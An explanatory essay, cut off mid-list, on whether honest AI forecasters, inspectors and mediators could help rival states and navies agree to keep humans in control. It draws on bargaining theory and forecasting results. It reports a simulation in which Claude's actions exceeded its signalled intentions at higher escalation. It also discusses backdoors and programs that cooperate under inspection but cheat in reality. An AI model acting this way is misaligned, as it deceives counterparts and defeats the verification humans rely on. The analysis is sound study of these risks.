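# Can honest AI help rivals agree to keep humans in control?

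## What competitive delegation is and what honest AI is supposed to change

Competitive delegation is handing decisions to AI because rivals do so, or may soon do so, even when every side would prefer that all of them held back. Suppose that two hostile navies each have officers review every target a computer proposes, and that each review takes ten minutes. Both governments want this review because the officers catch errors, and an erroneous strike could start a war that neither government wants. But a fleet whose software fires at once would probably beat a fleet that waits, and neither government can tell from outside whether the other still waits. So each gradually gives AI more of the work, first sorting sensor data, then ranking targets, and eventually deciding whether to fire when time is short. After some years, the two fleets are about as strong relative to each other as before,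 but both governments live with a risk they could have avoided.

The early part of this sequence already exists. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a United States strategy for joint military command in which AI organises and analyses incoming information, with growing speed and autonomy, so that commanders can decide faster. Part of the strategy covers nuclear command and communications. Commanders still make the decisions, so the strategy illustrates the pressure for speed but not yet the removal of the officers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect similar pressure on companies, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight of its investments and supply chains would lose ground to one that lets AI run them.

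Delegation is competitive in this sense only when a side would accept limits on itself in return for the same limits on its rival. Much delegation is not like this. For example, a hospital that lets software schedule its operating theatres because the software does it better has no wish for other hospitals to stop. A bargain is useful only when delegation is competitive. A restraint agreement is a bargain in which rivals limit what they delegate to AI, or how fast they do it.

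Human control, which such an agreement protects, means that people have the information, time and power to understand a decision, refuse it and reverse it. An officer with ten seconds instead of ten minutes has the formal power to refuse but no time to use it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests for approval may start to approve by habit, and that organisations may keep an expert in the chain merely to absorb the blame, which researchers call a "moral crumple zone". For a whole society, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines human agency as the practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. By that measure, a society can delegate a great deal without permanently losing agency, as long as it has a realistic way to take back what it delegated.

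### How people could lose control without any AI seizing it

Much of the writing on AI catastrophe concerns deliberate misuse or a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route, and begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting, and choosing what to buy. A less visible part, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more, is that economies and governments depend on people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, and labour's share of American output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order.

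AI that does this work better and more cheaply removes the dependence. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar revenue, as a partial preview. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to heed them. Competition sustains the process, because those who resist delegation eventually lose their place to those who do not. The losses also spread from one part of society to another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying for more of it, so a country cannot simply count on its politics to correct what happens in its economy.

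This can happen even if no AI system seeks power or malfunctions. Each system can meet its specification while the overall result drifts away from what people want. In the naval case, both fire-control systems may work exactly as their governments ordered. Making each system more obedient would not solve the problem, because the problem comes from what the two governments have reason to order.

According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people working alone will probably first face competition from teams of people and AI assistants, so the early stages may not involve autonomous systems. These teams could win by being more efficient, even if the values in their output differed systematically from those of people working without AI.

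The argument is a chain of plausible mechanisms supported by historical analogies. It doesn't measure how fast humans lose control, and Kulveit and colleagues call for better ways to measure that loss. The argument also implies a limit on what a restraint agreement could do, because rivalry is only one of the motives they list for states to automate. AI also makes administration cheaper, and AI officials don't take bribes or build their own power bases. A government that automates for those reasons would continue even under a perfect treaty with its neighbours.

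For the part that rivalry does drive, they conclude that limits on AI depend on international coordination. Limits have an economic cost, so if only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies may end up in countries where people have the least say. Even with coordination, they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

### Truthful AI, honest AI and AI that shares human goals

Rivals who would both gain from a deal can still fail to reach it, often because neither can believe what the other says about its strength or its future conduct. A source of information that both could believe might therefore help, and this is where honest AI comes in. The word needs care. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate properties that ordinary speech runs together. Let S stand for any statement:

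- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system is truthful if it is honest, meaning that it states only what it believes, and undeluded, meaning that it believes only what is true. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness, because an honest system can be mistaken. Evans and colleagues use "belief" in a thin sense. They would ascribe to a system whatever beliefs predict its behaviour where it acts competently and correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. They thought it unclear whether the models of 2021 had beliefs in this sense.

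They prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard because an outsider can check a statement against the world without first working out what a machine believes. A rule of honesty also leaves a loophole they call strategic delusion. If training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, the system may come to believe the falsehood. Since no system will ever be right about everything, their working standard is avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

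This advice is hard for rivals to follow. The statements they most need are ones such as a forecast of where an arms race leads, or a report on files that only the AI has read. They cannot check either against the facts when they have to decide, so they would have to rely on the AI's honesty and competence, however well a truthfulness rule might work in ordinary commerce.

Stating only what one believes is also too weak a requirement, because true statements can mislead. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, borrow an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. An inspector who answered questions about a treaty this way would be worse than no inspector, because the answers would mislead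 people without ever being false.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues propose that an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in the purpose of the exchange. On their account, Mary is dishonest, and so is a system that deludes itself in order to deceive. They offer this as a reply to Evans and colleagues. Rivals can use a definition between the two accounts, in which an honest AI system says only what it believes and does not try to mislead.

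An honest system may still decline to answer. The standard that Evans and colleagues propose would almost never require a system to disclose anything, and a system that has no beliefs and makes no statements satisfies all three of their definitions. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues likewise do not consider a lawyer dishonest for keeping quiet in court about facts that hurt her client, as long as she does not mislead the court, because her role openly permits the silence. An honest system may also be sincerely wrong.

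An honest AI system may have aims that its listener does not share. An adviser that one navy built to help it win could honestly tell the other navy that this was its purpose. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reject the view, held by some writers, that an honest AI system must also be aligned, meaning that it has the right human values. They argue that honesty is one value among several and that other values sometimes justify a lie, as when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding. Their argument seems right, and the naval example supports the same conclusion without an unusual moral dilemma. Honesty is useful to a rival because it does not depend on shared goals, so an opponent's system could be worth listening to if the rival knew that it was honest.

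### The case for optimism

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of very advanced AI, made the case at length in a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He starts from the idea that AI could be more transparent than people, so that one party could verify to another how a system works. Engineers can train a system for accurate prediction, test it on questions with known answers, reward it for lying to see whether the lies get past their checks, and examine the concepts inside it, none of which they can do with a human official such as a foreign minister.

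Shulman then suggests that parties that distrust each other could each train a system to predict the world, and use the same techniques to draw out what it treats as true. If the methods work, the answers should match, much as scientists of different religions have come to agree about the age of the dinosaurs. The leaders of the United States or China could each use a system that their own people had built or audited, so they would not have to take a foreigner's word. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman called the ability of different parties to trust that the AI is honest a "potentially absolutely critical linchpin".

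Shulman thinks this trust would be fairly easy to achieve once the technology is mature and everyone can train a system from textbook knowledge. It is harder before then, when one side has a large lead. That side is reluctant to hand over the system that gives it bargaining power, and it might have hidden a backdoor in it.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, proposes building AI tools that could fulfil the same hope. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) Forecasting systems with strong track records could lead different parties to similar expectations. Automated negotiation could help companies and states find and commit to "mutually desirable alternatives to racing". AI arms inspectors could help verify compliance with a treaty without leaking the secrets they see.

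Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want people to start on these tools now because, when AI improves quickly, a few months may determine whether a tool for managing a danger arrives before or after the danger. A small group can speed up a useful tool on its own, whereas delaying a harmful one more often takes agreement among many.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* goes further into design. In one sketch, a neutral system takes private input from each side and searches for a deal that all would think well of. In another, an AI auditor reads one organisation's confidential data and reports to a second organisation on questions the two have agreed on. Forethought wants better coordination because it thinks competitive pressure is otherwise likely to push AI developers to race as fast as they can, which is close to the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It says better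 coordination may be "close to necessary" for a safe transition. It also concedes that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not possible today, and that tools for confidential agreement would help price-fixers and coup plotters as well as diplomats.

The boldest version comes from Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. Goldhaber imagines that people and governments have AI advisers they trust, and that the advisers deserve this trust because their methods are reliable. The advisers also have enough of these methods in common to follow one another's reasoning. Goldhaber predicts that they would warn against a runaway acceleration of AI if, and only if, it is dangerous. Governments could act on the warning together, because each would know that the others were hearing the same advice.

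The "only if" matters because an adviser whose makers had decided its conclusion in advance would lose the trust that makes coordination possible. Goldhaber does not claim to know that wise advisers would favour a halt, and lists reasons for doubt, among them that advisers may entrench their users' existing beliefs and that the companies building them have an interest in playing down catastrophic risk.

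These proposals give honest AI three jobs. A forecaster tells rivals where the race is likely to lead and what each course of action would probably bring. An inspector examines one party's confidential records or facilities and reports a limited conclusion to the other, such as whether officers still review every target. A mediator hears each side in private and proposes terms but cannot impose them. *Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, describes an early form of the last two jobs. It suggests that truthful systems could broker deals as trusted third parties and later confirm whether each side kept its promises.

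An agreement also needs a shared interest in restraint and a means of enforcement, which good information alone does not supply. Each rival has to prefer mutual limits to its own prospects in an open race, and something has to leave a rival worse off for breaking the agreement than for keeping it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce certain treaty provisions, though the rivals would first have to agree to give the systems that power.

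## Why rivals fail to reach agreements that would benefit both

A race to delegate is wasteful even for the winner, who would rather have had the same result without the expense and the accidents. The political scientist Fearon made a similar point about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides know beforehand that fighting will take lives and money, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting. Fearon argued that the common explanations of war don't show why states fail to reach one. No world government exists to prevent wars, and a state may expect to gain more from a war than it loses, but neither fact explains why the two states can't agree to roughly what the war would have decided without fighting it.

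Suppose that the governments behind the two hostile navies, A and B, dispute a stretch of sea, and let 1 stand for the whole benefit of controlling it. If they race to hand firing decisions to software, A ends up controlling the sea with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Racing also leaves A worse off by a and B by b, counting both the money spent and the risk of an accidental war. Racing is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any agreement that gives it more than p − a, and B prefers any agreement that gives A less than p + b. Both sides therefore do better than racing if A's share is anywhere between p − a and p + b, which is called the bargaining range.

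Fearon gives the example of two people who have to divide $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting would leave each with an average gain of $30, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Fearon finds three reasons why rational states might still miss the range, and each has a counterpart in a delegation race:

- **Private information, with a reason to misrepresent it.** A knows how well its targeting software works and B does not. A gains by making it sound better than it is.
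- **Commitment problems.** A may promise to keep officers reviewing every target, but it may later have reason to let the software fire alone, and B knows this now.
- **Indivisible stakes.** If the first side to build a sufficiently powerful AI system would dominate the other, the two cannot each have half of being first.

Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can usually pay each other or bring other issues into the deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem. Rivals racing for a prize they can't divide could instead draw lots with the same odds and avoid the losses from racing, but the loser would have reason to ignore the result. In a race for dominant AI, the loser would have to stand by while the winner built the system. On Powell's account, the two basic obstacles to a deal are therefore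 private information and commitment problems. Honest AI could do much more about private information than about commitment.

### When one side has to guess how strong the other is

Suppose A would win a race with probability 0.4 if its software is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. A knows which it is, but B thinks the two are equally likely. If they race, each side loses 0.1, whoever wins. B offers A a share of the benefit, and A either accepts or races.

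Racing is worth 0.3 to a weak A and 0.6 to a strong A, so these are the lowest offers each would accept. If B offers 0.3, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.7. A strong A refuses, and the race is worth only 0.2 to B. B's average is 0.45. If B offers 0.6, A always accepts, but B keeps only 0.4. B does better on average by making the low offer, so the two sides race whenever A is strong, which is half the time, even though B would then have been better off giving up 0.6.

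| | Weak A gets | Strong A gets | B gets on average | Chance of a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B offers 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6, by racing | 0.45 | One half |
| B offers 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | None |
| B learns A's strength, then makes an offer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | None |

A cannot solve this by announcing that it is strong. If the announcement led B to raise its offer, a weak A would make the same announcement, so B learns nothing from it. Fearon proves that when talk has no direct effect on either side's payoffs, B makes the same offer whatever A says. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

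Russia misjudged Japan in 1904 because Japan's strength was secret. The Tsar's advisers were sure they would win a war and refused to make real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses, and it knew how much its own largely untested army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and if Japan had explained its war plan to prove them, it would have spoiled the plan.

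A side can make its claims more believable by doing something a weaker side would not dare do, such as mobilising troops. Fearon points out that such signals often work only because they create a real risk of war. In the naval case, the most convincing way to show that the software is good would be to let it fire without officers, which the agreement was supposed to prevent.

AI makes relative strength harder to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that nobody can count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, so two sides may both expect to win. A side may also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has hacked its systems, in which case its honest report of its own strength would be wrong. Even with identical data, analysts may disagree about what new software will do in battle. Fearon attributes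 such disagreements to the limits of human reasoning, and a shared forecast might reduce them.

If an inspector that B trusted could report A's strength, B would offer 0.3 to a weak A and 0.6 to a strong one. The races would stop, and B's average would rise from 0.45 to 0.55. This is the best case for honest AI in bargaining theory, but A gains nothing from it. With or without the inspector, a weak A gets 0.3 and a strong A gets 0.6. B keeps everything the two sides save by not racing, because B makes the offer.

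Disclosure can even leave a weak A worse off. If B thought a strong A more than 60 per cent likely, it would make the safe offer of 0.6 to everyone. Disclosure would then cut a weak A's share from 0.6 to 0.3, even though there was no race to prevent. B could make inspection attractive by promising A 0.05 more than A would expect to get from racing, which would still leave B with an average of 0.5. But once B learned that A was weak, it would have reason to go back to offering 0.3. So solving a problem that starts with missing information may also require a promise that B will keep.

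### When silence gives the answer away

Refusing inspection may not protect A. Suppose that disclosure is free and reliable, and that B knows A could disclose. A strong A will disclose if proving its strength gets it even slightly more than racing would, so B can infer that a silent A is weak. With many grades of strength, the strongest disclose first, because they don't want B to treat them as average. That lowers the average strength of those still silent, so the next strongest disclose too, and so on down to the weakest. Economists call this unravelling. A trusted inspector could therefore change what A gets even if A never let the inspector in.

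An AI adviser can cause a similar problem for the side it serves. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games in which a defender does worse with a well-informed AI on its side than with no AI. The defender would avoid this loss if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing. Otherwise, nobody can count on its silence, because it may have reason to disclose the facts once it knows them.

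*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews the cases in which unravelling fails. B may not know whether A is able to prove its strength, so silence may mean only that A has no way to do so. Proof may also take a lot of resources, or reveal something else that A has good reason to hide, as in an example the paper adapts from earlier work on war.

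Country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory without knowing how strong country 2's army is. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it does not attack without knowing where the weak point is. Inspectors measuring the army would also see the weak point, so country 2 refuses inspection even when its army is strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and the two go to war if the army is strong.

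Fire-control software poses the same difficulty, because a test thorough enough to show how well it works might also show how to fool it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI far more capable than people, similarly argues that a state may prefer an arms race to arms control if verification would expose too many military secrets.

### Disclosing only to a rival that has bound itself

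DiGiovanni and Clifton then ask what rivals could achieve if each could disclose its secrets conditionally. In their model, each player chooses a "commitment device", which can be pictured as a program that acts for the player and that the other programs can read. Country 2's program might reveal its army's strength and carry out an agreed division of the territory, but only if country 1's program also keeps to the deal and rules out a sneak attack. Otherwise, country 2's program reveals nothing and punishes country 1.

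They prove that, without a mediator, such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself while the others punished it. No player can then gain by switching to a different device. These outcomes include deals that waste nothing, even when the ability to disclose unconditionally would not prevent a war.

A condition of this kind can be circular. If each program waits to see what the other does, neither ever acts. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that simulates its counterpart and cooperates if the counterpart cooperates, but that also cooperates without checking in a small fraction of cases. This ends the chain of simulations, but it also means that a cheat sometimes goes unpunished. If the programs skip the check 1 per cent of the time, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

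The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- Nobody can forge the information that they disclose.
- Before any disclosure, the players agree on how likely each kind of opponent is.
- Each program can respond to the others' programs, and each really does control what its owner does.
- The players share a source of random numbers that they all trust.

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency or ability to commit, and they presented their result as an ideal to work towards. They also warned that people may disagree about which of several efficient deals is fair, so rivals with perfect commitment devices could still fail to agree on which deal to program in. A mediator might help them choose.

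### How rivals can know everything and still race

Now suppose there are no secrets. The disputed sea yields a prize worth 1 this year and another next year, and both sides care equally about the two years. A race in either year reduces each side's payoff by c, which is at most 0.2, and a race this year decides who gets both prizes. One side has a 0.7 chance of winning a race this year but a 0.2 chance next year, when its rival will have better software.

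If the declining side races now, it expects 0.7 of this year's prize and 0.7 of next year's, less the cost, or 1.4 − c. If it makes a deal instead, it can receive at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year it could get only 0.2 − c by racing, so the rising side has no reason to offer it more. The best peaceful deal is therefore worth 1.2 − c, which is less than 1.4 − c, so the declining side races now.

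Both sides would do better if they split each prize 0.7 to 0.3. The declining side would get 1.4 in total, the rising side would get 0.6, and each would save c. But the deal would require the rising side to give up 0.7 next year, when it could get away with giving 0.2 − c. Both sides know this today, so the declining side has no reason to trust the rising side's promise.

In this version, as in Fearon's, the rising side sets next year's terms. In Powell's version, the declining side makes the offers, so it can keep 0.2 + c next year because the rising side would accept 0.8 − c. The best peaceful deal is then worth 1.2 + c to the declining side, which races only if c is below 0.1. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the total that peace would save. Here the shift is worth 0.2 and peace saves 2c. A large enough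 loss from racing can therefore deter even a side that is losing ground, provided it keeps some bargaining power.

Honest AI cannot remove this motive by telling the two sides the truth, because they already know it. It could even create the motive. If the declining side had expected its chance to stay at 0.7 and was about to sign a deal, an honest forecaster would tell it that this year was its last good opportunity.

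Powell gives a historical case in which learning more about an opponent made war more likely. Through the 1930s, Britain and France made growing concessions to Hitler, partly because they did not know how much would satisfy him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became increasingly confident that he wanted more than it would ever give, and war came as this uncertainty faded. Powell also cites Fearon's finding that after a few years of civil war, the fighters usually understand each other's strength and resolve well, yet many such wars continue.

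In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army, and Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a war. Fearon judges such a promise "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thinks Germany's fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

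The same problem arises when neither side is in long-term decline, if a side gains enough by moving first. Suppose that the two navies are equal, that a race reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and that a navy which secretly switches to automatic fire wins with probability 0.65. Each side then needs a share of at least 0.55 (0.65 minus 0.1) to leave its officers in place, but the two shares add up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide. Rivals who expect to deal with each other again sometimes have a reason to keep a promise not to switch, but not if the first betrayal could destroy the victim.

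Inspection could help if it exposed the switch in time for the other navy to respond. Otherwise, as *The Manhattan Trap* points out, verification, unlike commitment, does not change the payoffs. It can reassure two sides that each want to hold back as long as the other does, but it does much less for a side whose rival would gain by cheating even if everyone found out.

Slowing the shift in power addresses the problem more directly. If the declining side's chance fell from 0.7 to 0.5 instead of 0.2, its best peaceful deal would be worth 1.5 − c, and it would prefer that to racing. A limit on how fast the rivals improve their AI could therefore make other agreements possible. Fearon notes that a rising state may itself want to give away or limit some of its new strength so that nobody attacks it first. European states once did something similar when a state that had gained territory let others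 make compensating gains.

Rivals have to be careful about what they trade, since a concession may itself shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. An agreement in which one side hands over advanced chips or pauses its strongest system might raise the same fear. Powell's analysis suggests that rivals can manage this risk if each step is small. In a version of the model in which war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, a single concession is sure to cause a war only if it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least about 11 percentage points.

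### Why promises about future AI are especially hard to believe

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies Fearon's and Powell's ideas to a possible American lead in AI. It examines how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use such a lead to destroy them as independent states. Governments that feared this might attack first. Good information could correct the fear if it is only a mistake about American intentions. But if the United States would have reason to break its word, it needs to change its own incentives or options.

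A government's promise not to seek overwhelming power is hard to rely on for two reasons. The "power shift problem" is that the penalty for breaking the promise has to outweigh the gains from overwhelming power, and a sum that looks huge today may look trivial after AI has transformed the economy. An aggressive government could agree to the penalty to appear restrained, then wait until the penalty no longer mattered. The "type shift problem" is that intentions can change when new leaders take office or when dominance comes within reach and starts to look attractive. An honest AI system that examined today's government might correctly report peaceful intentions, but that report might not predict what the government would do in five years.

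Even so, Patell and Guest don't think the effort is hopeless. Rivals will probably be unsure whether AI can give anyone such dominance, whether the United States will get there first, and what it would do afterwards. Given that uncertainty, a promise only has to be believable enough to make attacking look worse than waiting.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems with their own goals. He expects both obstacles to be severe, because people measure AI capabilities badly and because new abilities can appear suddenly as developers add data and computing power. He recommends better measurement for the first obstacle and a cap on capability growth for the second. Both remedies would also suit human rivals who compete through AI.

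Goldstein adds that enemies who want to limit a war need focal points, lines so obvious that each side expects the other to respect them. National borders and the distinction between soldiers and civilians have served this purpose, but AI systems may have neither territory nor civilians. Two human governments would be better placed because both would recognise a line such as "a person approves every strike", although they would still have to agree on what counts as approval.

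### Whether AI systems could make better promises than people

AI might also remove the obstacles it makes worse. DiGiovanni and Clifton agree with Shulman that AI could be more transparent than people, and add that it could become much better at making complicated conditional promises. In a well-known example, two players each submit a program to play a game in which players normally do better by cheating. Each program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and cheats otherwise. Neither player can gain by submitting something else, so both cooperate. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AI as capable as people could help states bind themselves, but note that this would assist coercion as well as cooperation.

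However, a copy offered for inspection may be fake. A could show B a peaceful program and install a different one on its ships. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise that proving which code controls a system is an obstacle to their scheme. Letting B examine the machine on the ship would be better, but A might keep another version offline and switch to it later. Even a genuine copy could mislead B, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation might cooperate there and cheat in reality. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton's design hides from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is.

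In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts that great intelligence alone will make AI systems transparent to one another. Systems produced by large-scale training may be as hard to interpret as brains. They may also differ from one another more than people do, and unlike people, they did not evolve to cooperate with each other. Even if a system redesigned itself to be easy to interpret, it could have secretly arranged something in the outside world beforehand. Leskelä considers having a much more powerful arbitrator judge whether the others' promises are sincere, but thinks this might take more resources than the agreements would save.

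A record of honesty is also weak evidence, as Leskelä notes, because a system that plans far ahead can choose to be honest only while little is at stake. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises, signalling what they intended and then acting. Over 21 games, the actions of Anthropic's model Claude matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. Its actions went beyond its signals 70 per cent of the time at middle levels and 60 per cent at the highest levels, so a rival that had learned to trust the early signals would have been misled. These results show why a rival should test a system's honesty at high stakes before relying on it there, but they don't predict how a current system would behave in a real crisis, because they come from simulations with models that have since been replaced.

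Better commitment would also be dangerous, because a side that can bind itself to keep a treaty may also be able to bind itself to carry out a threat. Leskelä expects cooperative promises to have some advantage over threats, because both parties to a treaty want to check that the promise is real, while the target of a threat can refuse to check. Threats made with simple automatic devices are an exception, since these devices are easy to understand and well suited to destruction. Leskelä's example is the system that the Soviet Union is thought to have built to launch nuclear retaliation with little human involvement.

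Using AI to make agreements credible can conflict with keeping people in control. A government can promise that its AI system will honour an agreement, but the promise is weak if the government can switch the system off or replace it. Giving up that power makes the promise stronger, but the government's own people can then no longer reverse the decision.

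## Shared forecasts of where a race leads

Two rivals can each be so confident of winning a race that no deal satisfies both. Suppose that both naval governments want a prize worth 1. Each thinks its own fleet would win a race to automatic fire with probability 0.7, and each would lose 0.1 by racing, whoever wins. Each therefore expects 0.6 from racing and will accept nothing less, but the prize is too small to give both of them 0.6. Now suppose that each government consults a forecaster with a good record, and both forecasters give each fleet about an even chance. Each government then expects only about 0.4 from racing, so both would prefer an equal split, which gives each 0.5.

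The two governments can reach a deal even if their estimates differ. If A puts its own chance of winning at pA and B puts its own at pB, a deal that both prefer to racing exists whenever pA + pB − 1 is smaller than their combined loss from racing. If that loss is 0.2, a deal becomes possible once both estimates fall from 0.7 to just below 0.6. A forecaster could also correct the governments' estimates of the loss. If both learned that an accidental war was more likely than they had thought, and that each would therefore lose 0.25 by racing, a deal would exist even if both still put their own chance of winning at 0.7.

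### Forecasters that rivals train separately

If rivals each trained their own AI forecaster, as Shulman suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview, matching answers could serve as a focal point for agreement. People who could not follow the reasoning could still see that systems built by opposing parties agreed.

Shulman also explained why such systems are hard to train on large events. A developer can train a system on what happened to a million individual workers, because one worker's year reveals little about another's. But there is only one world economy. If a developer trains a system whose knowledge stops in 2002 on whether a recession came in 2008, the system also picks up hints about unemployment and health in those years, so its later "forecasts" of them are partly memory. Shulman suggested using large events mainly as a test. A developer would train a system to reason well from old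 data, then check whether it could foresee developments missing from that data, such as quantum mechanics from the evidence of 1900. Arms races between great powers are much rarer than recessions, so even the test would have few cases.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

Metaculus is a website where people and AI systems forecast public events. Its seasonal Cup is its most popular tournament for people, and Metaculus (2026) lets bots enter but not win prizes. An AI system won the Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). One winner among many entrants may have been lucky, but AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year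 earlier that such systems could not compete with the best people.

Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus gave both teams the same 99 questions and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. It picked the bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The questions covered subjects from elections to nuclear risks, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and events settled them within months.

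*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each round. Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Round | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
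| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935), so it gives no real evidence that the professionals were better. The professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A government would therefore do better to choose a few systems with strong records than to poll every system available.

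In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute drew a similar conclusion from its own benchmark, which compares AI with people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by such people, disagrees in *Not So Fast*. It says AI has not matched them in its client work, though it admits that its sample is small. It also objects that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. That limitation matters more for an arms race than the exact ranking does.

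### Why these records transfer only in part

A government deciding whether to race needs to know what will happen if it races and if it holds back. It will do only one, so nobody can ever score the forecast for the other. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but puts conditional forecasts first among the kinds for which it is still unclear how far that success extends.

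Rivals can still score the parts of a race forecast that can be checked within a year, such as whether a rival opened a new data centre, whether its next model passed a certain test, or whether a navy reported an accident with automated weapons. The percentage of correct answers would not mean much, because it depends on how easy the questions were. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Rivals would therefore have to compare forecasters on the same questions.

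They would learn much less about the claims the decision depends on, such as whether the first side to automate would gain lasting dominance. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that the race will cause an accidental war within ten years, ten peaceful years won't show that the forecast was wrong, and evidence from a war would come too late.

Race outcomes also depend on secrets. *The copier line* examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with access to a market price for the event. It found that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. AI may still be able to forecast without a market, but no market price exists for how well a rival's classified software works. Agreement between two separately trained systems is also weaker evidence when both rely on the same price or the same newspapers, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. If each government instead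 gives its system its own secrets, the systems will have different evidence and may honestly disagree. To resolve the disagreement, the governments would have to share some of those secrets.

A forecast can also change what it predicts. If two rival navies believe a warning and slow down, the disaster does not happen, and the next warning may seem less credible. If one navy believes a forecast that it will fall behind in three years, it may attack this year.

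### When knowing the rival's strength increases the danger

Suppose that a forecaster overcame these difficulties and told both sides exactly how strong each was. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that this could make a disaster more likely. (The third author is the same Shulman who hopes that AI forecasters will bring rivals together.) Their model of a race to build the first powerful AI works as follows:

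- Each team has a capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
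- A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

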